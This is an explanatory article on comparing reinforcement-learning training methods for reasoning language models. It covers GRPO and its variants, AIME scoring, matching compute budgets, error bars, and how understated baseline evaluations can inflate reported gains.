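# How to compare reinforcement learning methods for reasoning models: compute, baselines, training seeds and confidence intervals

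## The training methods being compared and how AIME scores them

Reinforcement learning trains a model by grading its attempts and adjusting its weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. For language models, the grades at first came mostly from human preferences. In mathematics and programming, a short program can grade more strictly by checking whether the final answer matches the known one or whether the code passes its tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and they use it to train reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey since updated, credit DeepSeek's R1 model with showing that such training can bring out step-by-step reasoning without worked solutions to imitate.

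Researchers have since published many variants of the training algorithm, most of them small changes to one called GRPO. In a typical paper, the new variant beats GRPO by a few points on a high-school mathematics contest. The strength of this evidence depends on how much compute each method received, how well the researchers set up the losing method, how often they repeated the training, and which sources of random variation their error bars cover.

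### From a graded answer to a weight update

GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, comes from a DeepSeek paper, *DeepSeekMath* (2024). One round of it goes like this. The training program draws a batch of problems. For each problem the current model writes a group of G complete answers, called rollouts, choosing its words partly at random so that the rollouts differ. A checker then grades each one. DeepSeek's checker was itself a trained model, but the later work on reasoning mostly uses a plain rule: 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), +1 and −1 in *DAPO* (2025). From the rewards r, GRPO computes an advantage for each rollout, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

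$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the model writes eight rollouts for a problem and two are correct, with rewards of 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct rollout an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Rewards of +1 and −1 would give the same advantages, because the division cancels the difference in scale. Every token (a word or word fragment) gets the advantage of its whole rollout, and the update makes tokens with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable. If the eight rollouts are all correct or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem in that round.

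GRPO is based on PPO, which trains a second model, about as large as the one being trained, to predict the reward and compares each attempt's reward with that prediction. GRPO uses the group mean instead of the prediction, which saves a lot of memory and computation.

The variants also alter two other details of GRPO. A training program often makes several updates from one batch of rollouts, so after the first update the model differs slightly from the one that generated them. GRPO corrects for this with a ratio for each token, which is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. GRPO clips this ratio, commonly at 0.8 and 1.2, to keep one batch from changing the model too much. A token whose ratio has already passed the limit in the intended direction no longer contributes to the update. GRPO also averages over the tokens within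 each rollout before it averages over rollouts, so a token in a 10,000-token answer has a tenth of the weight of a token in a 1,000-token answer.

Four variants come up again and again:

- DAPO, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, raises the upper clipping limit to 1.28, weights all tokens in a group equally, penalises answers that run close to the length limit, and replaces all-right and all-wrong groups with fresh ones (dynamic sampling).
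- Dr. GRPO, introduced in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, removes the division by answer length, which lets long wrong answers off lightly, and the division by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to problems that the model almost always or almost never solves.
- GSPO uses one ratio for the whole answer, which in the notation of *HISPO* (2026) is the geometric mean of the token ratios, and clips that.
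- CISPO, which the company MiniMax introduced in *MiniMax-M1* (2025), caps the ratio but keeps every token in the update. MiniMax had found that ordinary clipping threw out rare words such as "However" and "Wait", where a chain of reasoning tends to change direction.

All five methods start from the same kind of graded rollouts and differ mainly in how they calculate an update from them. In a comparison, a method is the algorithm together with the settings that define it, such as the clipping limits. Each training run produces a checkpoint, a single saved model, which is what gets tested on AIME.

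### AIME as a test for models

The test is usually the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for students who did well in an earlier round. According to the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), which started it in 1983, students have three hours to answer 15 questions, each with an integer answer from 0 to 999. Each correct answer earns one point. There are two papers a year, AIME I and AIME II, so each year yields 30 problems. Inspect Evals' *AIME 2026*, a ready-made version for testing models, has 15 problems from each paper, and its scorer compares the model's answer with the correct one as numbers.

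Much of AIME's appeal comes from its integer answers. Grading them takes a few lines of code, and a blind guess succeeds about once in a thousand tries. The format has also spread to training data. *DAPO* cites AIME as the inspiration for using a language model to rewrite training problems so that their answers became integers. Where the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the new problem asked for a + b + c.

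With 30 problems, each is worth 3.3 percentage points. On a single pass a model can score 30.0 or 33.3, but nothing in between.

AIME is now too easy for the strongest models, but it remains a standard test for small open models. In *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) compared a new variant called EAPO with GRPO and four other methods on models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Their tests included the AIME problems of 2024, 2025 and 2026 and 33 problems from the 2026 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). Models of this size still have plenty of room to improve on these problems. Before this training, the smallest base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, got 10.7% on AIME 2024 and 3.9% on HMMT.

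### avg@k and pass@k

A model's output is partly random, so the same checkpoint gets a different score each time it is tested. Researchers therefore sample several answers to each problem. The most common summary is avg@k, the share of k answers that are correct, averaged over the problems. It estimates pass@1, the chance that a single answer is right. For AIME's 30 problems, avg@32 uses 960 graded answers, each worth about a tenth of a percentage point. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) includes a table of published reasoning models in which k ranges from 1 to 64.

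pass@k answers another question: how likely is it that at least one of k answers is correct? Suppose a model gives n answers to a problem, of which c are correct. The usual estimator, which Yeo and colleagues take from work on code-writing models by Mark Chen and colleagues in 2021, is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over the problems. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k answers that contain no correct one. With n = 8, c = 2 and k = 4, there are 70 ways to choose four answers, and 15 of them miss both correct ones. pass@4 is then 1 − 15/70, or 79%, while avg@8 for the same problem is 25%. It is tempting to take the 25% and compute 1 − 0.75⁴ instead, which gives 68%. On average that shortcut comes out too low, whereas the estimator above is unbiased: over many repetitions it averages to the true value.

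The two measures can move in opposite directions. When Yeo and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, its avg@32 on AIME 2024 rose from 10.7 to 12.5, but its pass@32 fell from 43.3 to 33.3. With 32 answers per problem, pass@32 is the share of problems solved at least once. So the trained model gave about 17 more correct answers out of 960, but solved only 10 problems at least once, down from 13. Perhaps GRPO made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve and reduced the range of problems it could solve at all, though a difference of three problems is weak evidence.

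### Standard deviation, standard error and confidence interval

Averaging many answers per problem makes very small score differences visible. *DAPO* added its changes to GRPO one by one, and avg@32 on AIME 2024 rose from 30 to 36, 38, 41, 42 and then 50. Three of those five gains are less than one problem is worth. Judging whether a gain that small could be luck requires a measure of spread, and three are in common use.

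Suppose one checkpoint is evaluated on AIME ten times and solves 8, 10, 9, 12, 7, 10, 11, 9, 8 and 6 of the 30 problems. The mean is 9 problems, or 30.0%.

| Measure | What it describes | Value here |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard deviation | How far single passes typically fall from their mean | 6.1 points |
| Standard error | How far the mean of ten passes would typically fall from the true mean (standard deviation divided by √10) | 1.9 points |
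| 95% confidence interval | A range computed so that, over many repetitions of the study, 95% of such ranges would contain the true mean | 25.6% to 34.4% |

The interval is the mean plus or minus 2.26 standard errors. The multiplier comes from Student's t-distribution for ten observations and would fall toward 1.96 with many more passes. More passes also shrink the standard error, but the standard deviation stays about the same because it measures how much scores vary from one pass to another.

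A researcher could correctly report this result as 30.0 ± 6.1, 30.0 ± 1.9 or 30.0 ± 4.4. Papers often don't specify which kind of plus-or-minus figure they give, and a reader who mistakes a standard error for a confidence interval will think the result is more than twice as precise as it is. Many tables give no such figure, including those with the main results of DAPO and EAPO.

The spread in the example is not unusually large. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each on three mathematics tests and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. Scores varied most on the small tests, such as AIME 2024.

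### Three claims that one score can support

The interval above describes one checkpoint on one fixed set of problems. Papers usually make broader claims, which need more evidence, as the results of Yeo and colleagues illustrate. Starting from Qwen3-4B-Base, their EAPO checkpoint reached an avg@32 of 20.2 on AIME 2024. The best rival checkpoint, trained with a method called RLRT, reached 15.3.

The narrowest claim, that one checkpoint scores higher than another on these 30 problems, requires enough sampled answers from both under the same test conditions. Here the models differ by about 47 correct answers out of 960 each, more than sampling luck would easily produce. Other published gains are less secure. When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested a group of 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning models on AIME 2024, all the improvements fell within the range of the starting model's own scores across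 repeated passes.

A broader claim, that the checkpoint is better at contest mathematics, needs more problems, preferably ones that played no part in developing the method. For this claim, the 30 problems are a sample of all those the contest might have set, and asking the same 30 repeatedly gives no information about the rest. Yeo and colleagues used 297 problems from six sources, and EAPO, trained from this starting model, had the highest avg@32 on all six. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, set aside 1,000 problems from their training collection and tracked accuracy on those as well as on AIME 2024. This precaution matters because Hochlehnert and colleagues found that models trained by reinforcement learning did markedly worse on the newer AIME 2025, which suggests overfitting to the older test.

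The main claim in most papers is that a method produces better models, but a checkpoint is only one of the models the method might have produced. Training again from the same start, with the problems in another order and different random rollouts, produces a different model with a different score. Evidence about the method therefore requires several training runs for each method and a comparison of their averages. *RPO* (2026), for example, repeated each training three times and compared mean accuracies. Yeo and colleagues list a single random seed, 42, among their training settings. They trained from four different starting models, and EAPO had the highest mean accuracy from each, which is some evidence for the method itself. However, sampling more answers from the existing checkpoints can't show how much a second run from the same start would have changed the scores.

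## What equal compute means: steps, rollouts, tokens and GPU-hours

Averaging several training runs for each method doesn't make a comparison fair if one method's runs used more compute. Scores usually keep rising as training goes on, so a method that gets more compute will often look better even if it isn't. Papers commonly match methods on some budget, but they may measure it in weight updates, rollouts, tokens, arithmetic operations or GPU-hours (one graphics processor working for one hour). Two runs that match on one of these measures can differ several-fold on another. A fair comparison also requires equal tuning effort and equal sampling at test time, and matching the training budget doesn't guarantee either.

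### Counting rollouts and operations

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, write the number of rollouts in a training run as

$$C = B_p \times n \times M$$

where B_p is the number of problems per step, n the number of rollouts per problem and M the number of steps. Suppose GRPO trains on 128 problems per step with 8 rollouts each, for 500 steps. That makes 1,024 rollouts per step and 512,000 in all. If the average answer is 4,000 tokens long, the run generates about 2 billion tokens.

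A common rule of thumb is that a model with N parameters takes about 2N operations to generate a token and about 6N more to train on it. Generation takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Training takes 2N operations to run the model forward again and 4N to work backward and find how each weight should change. GRPO therefore spends about 8N operations on every token in the example.

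The rule leaves out attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones, which takes more compute as answers get longer. It also leaves out extra passes that some methods need. The original form of GRPO penalises the model for drifting away from a frozen copy of the starting model, so every rollout must also run through that copy, which adds another 2N per token. DAPO drops this penalty, so each of its tokens takes slightly less compute.

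### One variant, five budgets

A variant might learn only from mixed groups, those with both right and wrong answers. It discards the uniform groups and draws new problems until it has 128 mixed ones. If it discards 60% of its groups, it must generate 128/0.4 = 320 groups, or 2,560 rollouts, per step. That is 2.5 times as many as GRPO, although the variant still trains on only 1,024. The number of steps it should get depends on whether the comparison equalizes the rollouts generated or the rollouts trained on.

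At equal steps it gets 500 and generates 1.28 million rollouts. This way of matching hides the whole cost of refilling the batch.

At equal rollouts, the variant gets 512,000/2,560 = 200 steps. This comparison counts every discarded answer, but it treats a discarded rollout as using as much compute as one that the variant also trains on. It also ignores answer length.

Matching the number of operations gives the variant a step count in between. In units of N operations per token of answer length, a GRPO step takes 1,024 × 8 = 8,192. A step of the variant takes 2,560 × 2 for generation and 1,024 × 6 for training, or 11,264 in total. That is 1.375 times as much, so the variant gets about 364 steps.

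The figure of 364 steps assumes that the GRPO implementation spends the full 6N per token even on uniform groups, which provide no learning signal. If 60% of GRPO's groups are also uniform and the implementation skips them during training, GRPO trains on only about 410 rollouts per step. Each GRPO step then costs about 4,506 units, and the variant gets only 200 steps, the same as at equal rollouts.

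Operation counts also predict GPU time poorly. A model generates tokens one after another, which leaves much of a GPU's arithmetic capacity idle, but in training it can process all the tokens of an answer at once. In the main experiments of Khatri and colleagues, 64 of the 80 GPUs generated rollouts and 16 trained on them. If both sets of GPUs were always busy and the trainers used every rollout, generating a token took four times as much GPU time as training on it, despite needing a third of the operations. At that ratio, a GRPO step takes 1,024 × 5 = 5,120 units of GPU time and a step of the variant takes 2,560 × 4 + 1,024 = 11,264, so the variant gets 227 steps for the same GPU time.

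Suppose, finally, that the variant also teaches the model to write answers 1.5 times as long.

| Matched on | Variant's steps, equal answer length | Variant's steps, answers 1.5 times as long |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steps | 500 | 500 |
| Operations | 364 | 242 |
| GPU-hours (generation four times as slow as training) | 227 | 152 |
| Rollouts | 200 | 200 |
| Generated tokens | 200 | 133 |

All ten entries are "equal compute" in some sense, but the largest is nearly four times the smallest. If a paper gives only the number of steps, readers can't tell which row applies.

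GPU-hours come closest to what a laboratory pays, but they depend on the hardware and software as well as the method. Khatri and colleagues compared two schedules for the same kind of training. One alternated between generation and training on successive batches, while the other, PipelineRL, kept the generating GPUs running continuously and updated their weights in the middle of an answer. PipelineRL reached a similar final accuracy in far fewer GPU-hours, largely because the GPUs were idle less. If a research group used PipelineRL for its new method and the alternating schedule for GRPO, the new method would look more efficient for reasons unrelated to its update rule.

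### DAPO's claim about training steps

The variant above is a simplified version of DAPO that includes its dynamic sampling. The best-known efficiency claim for DAPO is that it beat a DeepSeek model trained from the same 32-billion-parameter base with half as many training steps, scoring 50 points to 47 on AIME 2024. The accompanying graph in *DAPO* measures training in weight updates.

Updates are an awkward unit here because their number depends on how finely the program divides a batch. DAPO's batches held 512 problems with 16 rollouts each, and the program split these 8,192 rollouts into 16 updates, but another program could use them all in a single update. The count also leaves out every group that dynamic sampling discarded. If a fraction f of groups is uniform and therefore discarded, the program must generate 1/(1 − f) times as many rollouts as it keeps: 1.25 times at 20%, 2.5 times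 at 60% and 5 times at 80%. With batches of equal size, halving the number of steps saves rollouts only if f stays below one half, and f is likely to grow during training. DAPO reports that the share of problems the model always solved rose steadily, and gives this as the reason for introducing dynamic sampling.

They acknowledge that dynamic sampling requires more generation, but they give no count of the extra rollouts. They report that it did not significantly affect overall training time, and that a run with it reached the same score sooner than a run without it because it needed fewer steps. They argue that in a synchronised system all the GPUs wait for the few longest answers to finish, so additional rollouts of ordinary length can use otherwise idle time. This is plausible for their system, but the argument concerns elapsed time on hardware with spare capacity and does not carry over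 to a system that keeps its GPUs busy. Khatri and colleagues found refilling inefficient in theirs because each generating GPU had a fixed share of the problems, so one that drew many uniform groups could hold up the rest. When they tested DAPO, they gave it a larger batch, 1,280 rollouts against 768 for their own recipe, and dropped the uniform groups without replacing them. This still left more than 768 rollouts, so they judged that the substitution, if anything, favoured DAPO.

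The missing count matters because dynamic sampling came with the largest single gain in DAPO's series of additions, from 42 to 50, and is the only one that adds rollouts to a step. In the worked example, GRPO trains on 128 × 0.4 × 500 = 25,600 mixed groups in 500 steps. The variant reaches that number in 200 steps, and in 500 it trains on 64,000, or 2.5 times as many. If the share of uniform groups is the same for both, refilling produces no more mixed groups per rollout. It puts them into fewer, larger updates, which may be steadier.

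There is little evidence from elsewhere on whether dynamic sampling is worth the extra compute. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that, with groups of eight, dynamic sampling substantially increased the compute per step and raised the quantity that training directly maximises, but did not improve accuracy. The paper's explanation is that the filter can remove the correct answers to a problem and leave only the inferior ones. DAPO's filter removes whole groups of answers, so the experiment may have tested a different filter.

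Dynamic sampling also does little for the hardest problems. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, all eight answers in a group of eight will be wrong about two-thirds of the time, and DAPO discards those groups. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that a fixed group size therefore concentrates training on problems of medium difficulty, and proposes adapting the number of samples to each problem. For such methods, n in the budget formula has to be an average.

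### When equal steps is the right control

Matching on steps suits a comparison of two update rules. If GRPO and Dr. GRPO both draw 1,024 rollouts per step and make one update from them, 500 steps give each the same number of rollouts and updates. Apart from luck, any difference in score comes from how each rule used its rollouts. Matching on GPU-hours would only add differences in software to the comparison. Steps are also a reasonable measure for a laboratory with spare GPUs but little time, since it can generate extra rollouts in parallel but has to make updates one after another.

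Even when two runs differ only in their update rule, the same number of steps can use different numbers of tokens as training proceeds. GRPO divides the loss by answer length and Dr. GRPO doesn't, so the two models may end up writing answers of different lengths. The researcher should therefore report both steps and tokens.

Comparing methods at equal steps is misleading when one of them changes what goes into a step, by refilling the batch, drawing larger groups or running a second model. A better control is often easy to arrange. In the worked example, the researcher could run GRPO with 320 problems per step instead of 128, which would generate the same 2,560 rollouts as the variant and yield about 128 mixed groups. Steps and rollouts would then match, as would tokens if answers are equally long. The comparison would isolate the effect of refilling, which is to keep the number of mixed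 groups constant across steps. The GRPO run should also average over the mixed groups only, as the variant does, because Khatri and colleagues found that this change alone raised final accuracy, and it needs no extra rollouts.

Matching rollouts is usually fairer when methods differ in how they sample. Cui, Long and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Knows Another Way*, tested PSRA, a method that adds hints about solution strategies to some prompts. For each problem, PSRA samples two rollouts from each of six prompts, five with a hint and one without. It then distributes an average of ten more per problem to the prompts most likely to give mixed groups. Because this averages 22 rollouts per problem, Cui, Long and colleagues gave every competing method 22 as well. Starting from a 7-billion-parameter model, training with PSRA gave scores of 12.8 on AIME 2024 and 9.8 on AIME 2025, compared with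 10.8 and 6.9 for GRPO.

A side experiment in the same paper is more persuasive than the matched result, because a larger number of rollouts can't explain PSRA's lead. Without the ten additional rollouts, PSRA averaged 35.9 across six sets of mathematics problems with 12 rollouts per problem, while GRPO averaged 34.6 with 22. The budget leaves out the work of finding the strategies before training, which Cui and colleagues describe as light compared with the training itself.

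### Fitting a curve to score and compute

Each of these comparisons still ends at one chosen budget. Khatri and colleagues instead measured accuracy throughout training and fitted a curve to it, in a study that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Most of the work used a model of 8 billion parameters. Their curve is

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here C is compute in GPU-hours, R(C) is the share of correct answers on held-out problems, and R₀ is the starting value of that share. A is the ceiling that accuracy approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and the exponent B sets how steeply accuracy climbs around that point. A method can be better because its ceiling is higher or because it approaches the same ceiling sooner.

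To fit the curve, they tested the model on the held-out problems every 100 steps, sampling 16 answers per problem. They usually excluded the first 1,500 GPU-hours from the fit because accuracy rises quickly and irregularly during that period. Fitting all three parameters at once was difficult, so they used a grid search. They paired every ceiling from 0.450 to 0.800, in steps of 0.005, with each of 100 values of C_mid between 100 and 40,000 GPU-hours. They then found the best B for each pair and kept the combination with the smallest total squared error.

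Such a curve should predict accuracy beyond the data used to fit it. In the largest run on the 8-billion-parameter model, the curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the results over the next 50,000. Its estimated ceiling was 0.645 whether the fit started at 1,500 or 5,000 GPU-hours. A power law, the form researchers normally use for pretraining (the earlier stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text), did much worse. Its estimated ceiling fell from 1.0 to 0.74 when the start of the fit moved from 1,500 to 5,000 GPU-hours.

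Khatri and colleagues trained their final recipe, ScaleRL, three times to see how much the ceiling varies by chance. The ceilings varied by at most ±0.015, and the researchers adopted ±0.02 as the margin of error. Three runs give only a rough idea of the spread. ScaleRL was also chosen for its stability, so the margin may be too small for methods that train less smoothly.

Numerical precision had one of the largest effects they found. Generation and training use different software, so the same token gets slightly different probabilities in each. This distorts the probability ratio that GRPO and similar methods depend on. Computing the model's last layer with 32-bit numbers during both generation and training reduces the mismatch, and in their baseline it raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

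The difference is more than four times the margin of error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The exact figures are less certain, because the baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours and its ceiling had to be estimated from roughly 15 test points. In the complete ScaleRL recipe, the 8-billion-parameter model did about as well without the precision fix. Similarly, CISPO had a much higher ceiling than DAPO's update rule in the baseline, but within ScaleRL the two ceilings were within the margin of error and CISPO was only more efficient, with a B of 2.01 against 1.77. So a comparison inside a weak recipe can greatly overstate how much a component matters in a good one.

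### Learning curves that cross

If two methods have different ceilings and speeds, the better method can depend on the budget. Suppose two methods start from an accuracy of 30% and both have B = 2. The fast one has a ceiling of 55% and a midpoint of 1,000 GPU-hours. The slow one has a ceiling of 65% and a midpoint of 3,000 GPU-hours. After 2,000 GPU-hours, the fast method leads by 50% to 41%. The curves cross at about 4,400 GPU-hours, and by 10,000 the slow method leads by 62% to 55%. Correct measurements would therefore favor the fast method in a paper that stopped at 2,000 GPU-hours and the slow method in one that stopped at 10,000.

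Khatri and colleagues found such reversals. Raising the maximum answer length from 14,000 to about 32,000 tokens made accuracy rise more slowly at first but raised its ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645. The midpoint moved from about 2,500 to 11,300 GPU-hours. Raising the batch size from 768 to 2,048 had almost the same effect, with a ceiling of 0.645 and a midpoint of 10,900 GPU-hours. Smaller batches did better early on but then fell behind.

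They also compared ScaleRL with recipes modelled on GRPO, DAPO, MiniMax-M1 and Magistral, a reasoning model from Mistral. They warn that methods that look better with little compute can turn out worse with a lot. Their GRPO run became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours, as more and more answers ran into the length limit, so a shorter comparison would not have shown the problem.

Most academic studies end much sooner. Eight GPUs running for three days provide 576 GPU-hours, less than the initial part of training that Khatri and colleagues usually discarded. The comparison is only rough for studies that use other models or slower GPUs, but it suggests that many published rankings describe only the early part of training.

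### The best group size depends on the budget

Even when two methods have the same total compute budget, it may be divided better for one than for the other. Cheng, Xie and colleagues studied how to divide a budget by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO. They varied the number of problems per step from 32 to 1,024 and the number of rollouts per problem from 8 to 2,048, with a cap on the product of the two. Before training, the model solved the problems in one set 30% to 60% of the time and those in a harder set at most about 6% of the time. The experiments, including further tests on two other models, took about 120,000 GPU-hours.

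The best number of rollouts per problem, or group size, rose with the total budget and then levelled off. Small groups improved faster at first but plateaued earlier than large ones. On the easier problems the best size levelled off at 512, and groups of 2,048 did no better. On the harder problems it levelled off sooner, because large groups used many rollouts on problems that the model still couldn't solve. The number of problems per step mattered less within a moderate range.

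A shared group size could therefore favour one method. Suppose that, at a certain budget, a new variant works best with 16 rollouts per problem and GRPO works best with 64. Giving both 16 would compare the variant at its best with GRPO at less than its best. Cheng, Xie and colleagues found the same general trend with PPO and CISPO as with GRPO, but they did not measure whether the best group size at a given budget differs between methods. It is safer to try several group sizes for each method and compare each method's best result at each budget.

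Khatri and colleagues varied the group size from 8 to 32 and saw almost no effect, which seems to conflict with this. But they covered a much narrower range and kept the number of rollouts per step fixed, so larger groups meant fewer problems per step. Within that range, a shared group size may do little harm.

Cheng, Xie and colleagues counted rollouts because nobody can know before a run how many tokens it will produce. When they repeated the analysis in tokens, the relation between budget and best group size looked nearly the same, because the average number of tokens per rollout varied little. This suggests that counting rollouts is adequate for comparing runs of the same method. When methods produce answers of different lengths, as when only one has a length penalty, their rollouts take different amounts of compute, so researchers should count tokens as well.

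### When the plateau is out of reach

The ceiling A is an attractive number for ranking methods, but small studies may be unable to estimate it. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, argue that accuracy usually levels off far beyond the budgets of most compute-limited projects. They compared the curve of Khatri and colleagues with a simpler one that some other groups have used:

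$$R(C) = R_0 + b \log(C/C_{\text{ref}})$$

In this log-linear law, R₀ is the accuracy at a reference budget C_ref, and each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. The law has no ceiling, so it must fail at large enough budgets, but it has fewer parameters to estimate.

They fitted both curves to the first 200 steps of two GRPO runs that started from a 14-billion-parameter model, then continued the runs to step 350. The two curves were often nearly indistinguishable over those 200 steps. Afterwards, the run trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the log-linear prediction, while the run trained on mathematics and programming levelled off on AIME and several other tests, as the curve with a ceiling predicted. One run on each side is too few to establish which law is better in general, but the experiment shows that a good fit to early training can't tell us whether a plateau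 is coming. An estimate of A from a short run is therefore unreliable.

The same experiment shows a problem with measuring compute in steps. The continued runs had 75% more steps but used nearly twice the GPU-hours, so the added steps each used about a third more GPU-hours, on average, than the earlier ones.

Where the curve is log-linear, we can also easily estimate how much of a published gain extra compute could explain. Suppose accuracy rises by 5 points for every doubling of rollouts. The variant in the worked example generates 2.5 times as many rollouts as GRPO at equal steps, which is 1.32 doublings. If adding rollouts to each step helps as much as adding steps, the variant would finish 6.6 points ahead without being any better per rollout. Gains of that size are common in papers that compare methods at equal steps.

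### Plotting score against compute

The remedy is to plot each method's score against compute over the whole of training. At every saved checkpoint, the training program can log the number of updates, rollouts generated (including discarded ones), tokens generated, tokens trained on, and GPU-hours. Anyone can then plot the same scores against a different resource. In the worked example, a researcher who ran both methods for 500 steps could compare GRPO's final checkpoint with the variant's checkpoints near steps 200, 227 and 364, without any new training.

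This is fair only if an intermediate checkpoint performs about as well as a shorter run would. That assumption holds best when the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, stays constant after a short warm-up, as it did for DAPO and ScaleRL. Many other runs lower it gradually toward their planned end. A checkpoint taken halfway through such a run may score lower than a run planned to end there.

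Testing also uses compute. ScaleRL's standard runs generated 76,800 training rollouts between tests, and each test took 16,000 answers (16 for each of 1,000 problems), about a fifth as many. A smaller study can test less often, but it also has to decide whether to use its GPU-hours for longer training runs or more of them.

A comparison can also depend on the choice of test. In the ScaleRL experiments, runs with small batches stopped improving on outside benchmarks while they were still improving on held-out problems from the training collection. A study that makes claims about AIME therefore needs to show the AIME curve too, even though it is noisy with only 30 problems.

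If both methods' scores are plotted against compute on one graph, a reader can compare the scores at a given budget or the budgets needed to reach a given score. If one curve is higher at every budget plotted, whether the axis shows rollouts, tokens or GPU-hours, the ranking doesn't depend on the choice of endpoint. If the curves cross, a paper should state the range of budgets in which each method leads.

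## What counts as a fair baseline: tuning, prompts, test-time budget and choice of checkpoint

Besides the training budget, the researcher chooses how to test the starting model, how many answers and tokens to allow at test time, how much to tune the competing method, and which checkpoint from a run to report. Any of these choices can add several points to a claimed gain.

### The starting model's score

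A paper that claims to have raised a model's accuracy needs to report the accuracy before training, and it is easy to underestimate this baseline. The grading program usually looks for the final answer inside the LaTeX command \boxed{} and counts an answer anywhere else as wrong. Suppose a model works out the right answer 60% of the time but puts its answer in the box only 80% of the time. If the two are independent, it scores 48%. Training that taught it only to use the box every time would raise its score to 60%.

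Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) argued in a blog post, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, that many striking results relied on baseline scores that were too low. They took seven widely shared papers and compared the score each reported for the model before RL training with the figure from the model's developers or from the standardised tests of Hochlehnert and colleagues. Most of the papers had reported a much lower score than these sources. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when properly tested.

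*Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, by Baobao Algorithm Notes, lists seven papers. Three of them reward a model for its own confidence: *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* and *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization*. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* rewards agreement among the model's answers, and VeriFree trains on reference answers without a checker. Another paper trains on a single example. The seventh, *Spurious Rewards* by Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), has the clearest figures.

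*Spurious Rewards* trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, using several rewards that had little or nothing to do with whether an answer was right, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. It reported a starting score of 49.4%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured 64.3% for the same model. Graphcore Research's blog review of the paper therefore took about 15 points off each gain. The table subtracts the exact difference, 14.9 points, from the gains that Chandak and colleagues quote.

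| What the reward was for | Reported gain | Score after training | Gain over 64.3% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any answer in a box | 16.4 | 65.8 | 1.5 |
| Nothing (random) | 21.4 | 70.8 | 6.5 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.6 | 74.0 | 9.7 |
| The model's most common answer | 26.5 | 75.9 | 11.6 |
| Correct answers | 28.8 | 78.2 | 13.9 |

Almost nothing remains of the gain from rewarding the box, and about half remains of the gain from rewarding correct answers. (Why random rewards would help at all is a separate dispute, which *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes as open.)

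The subtraction may understate the gain from training, though, because it compares a trained model in one test set-up with an untrained model in another. If the better set-up would also raise the trained model's score, the gain is larger than the last column shows. If training had already taught the model whatever the better set-up supplies, the last column is about right. To find out, someone would have to run both checkpoints in both set-ups. Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers instead, and asked that future papers release their checkpoints and individual outputs.

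Shao and colleagues still report gains of 21.4 points for random rewards and 29.1 for correct ones in the abstracts of both the February 2026 revision and the ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards*. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, they wrote that their results hold across several prompts. They also showed that the starting score depends heavily on the prompt. Adding "Let's solve this using Python." raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15.0 points without any training, about as much as the gap between the two baselines. A prompt of meaningless placeholder text raised its MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt and beat every established prompt they tried, including the one from Hochlehnert and colleagues.

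The Python sentence helped the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B even more, adding 24.2 points. According to Baobao Algorithm Notes, the single-example paper trained this same model from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH-500. The two studies may have tested it differently, but a gain of 37.6 points is less impressive if one sentence can produce most of it.

Several other details can lower a starting score. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that Qwen base models do much worse with the official chat template, the markers that format a prompt as a conversation, and concluded that studies probably underestimate accuracy at the start of training. The program that extracts answers also affects the score. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) reports that when the evaluation code for Qwen2.5-Math doesn't find a letter from A to E in a multiple-choice answer by its usual method, it searches the text for one. A program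 without that step would mark some answers wrong that this one accepts.

There is therefore no single correct baseline. A reasonable procedure is to write down a few prompts in advance, choose the best one for each checkpoint on problems outside the test, and report how many answers the grader couldn't read. Chandak and colleagues would include prompts that contain worked examples. They concede that it isn't fully fair to compare a trained model without examples to an untrained model with them, but they argue that training that improves reasoning should at least help more than adding a few examples to the prompt, which is easy to do.

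An understated starting score affects how to interpret the difference between GRPO and a new variant, even though it doesn't change the size of that difference when both start from the same model and are evaluated on the same test. When most of the available gain comes from learning the answer format, the higher-scoring method may only have learned the format faster.

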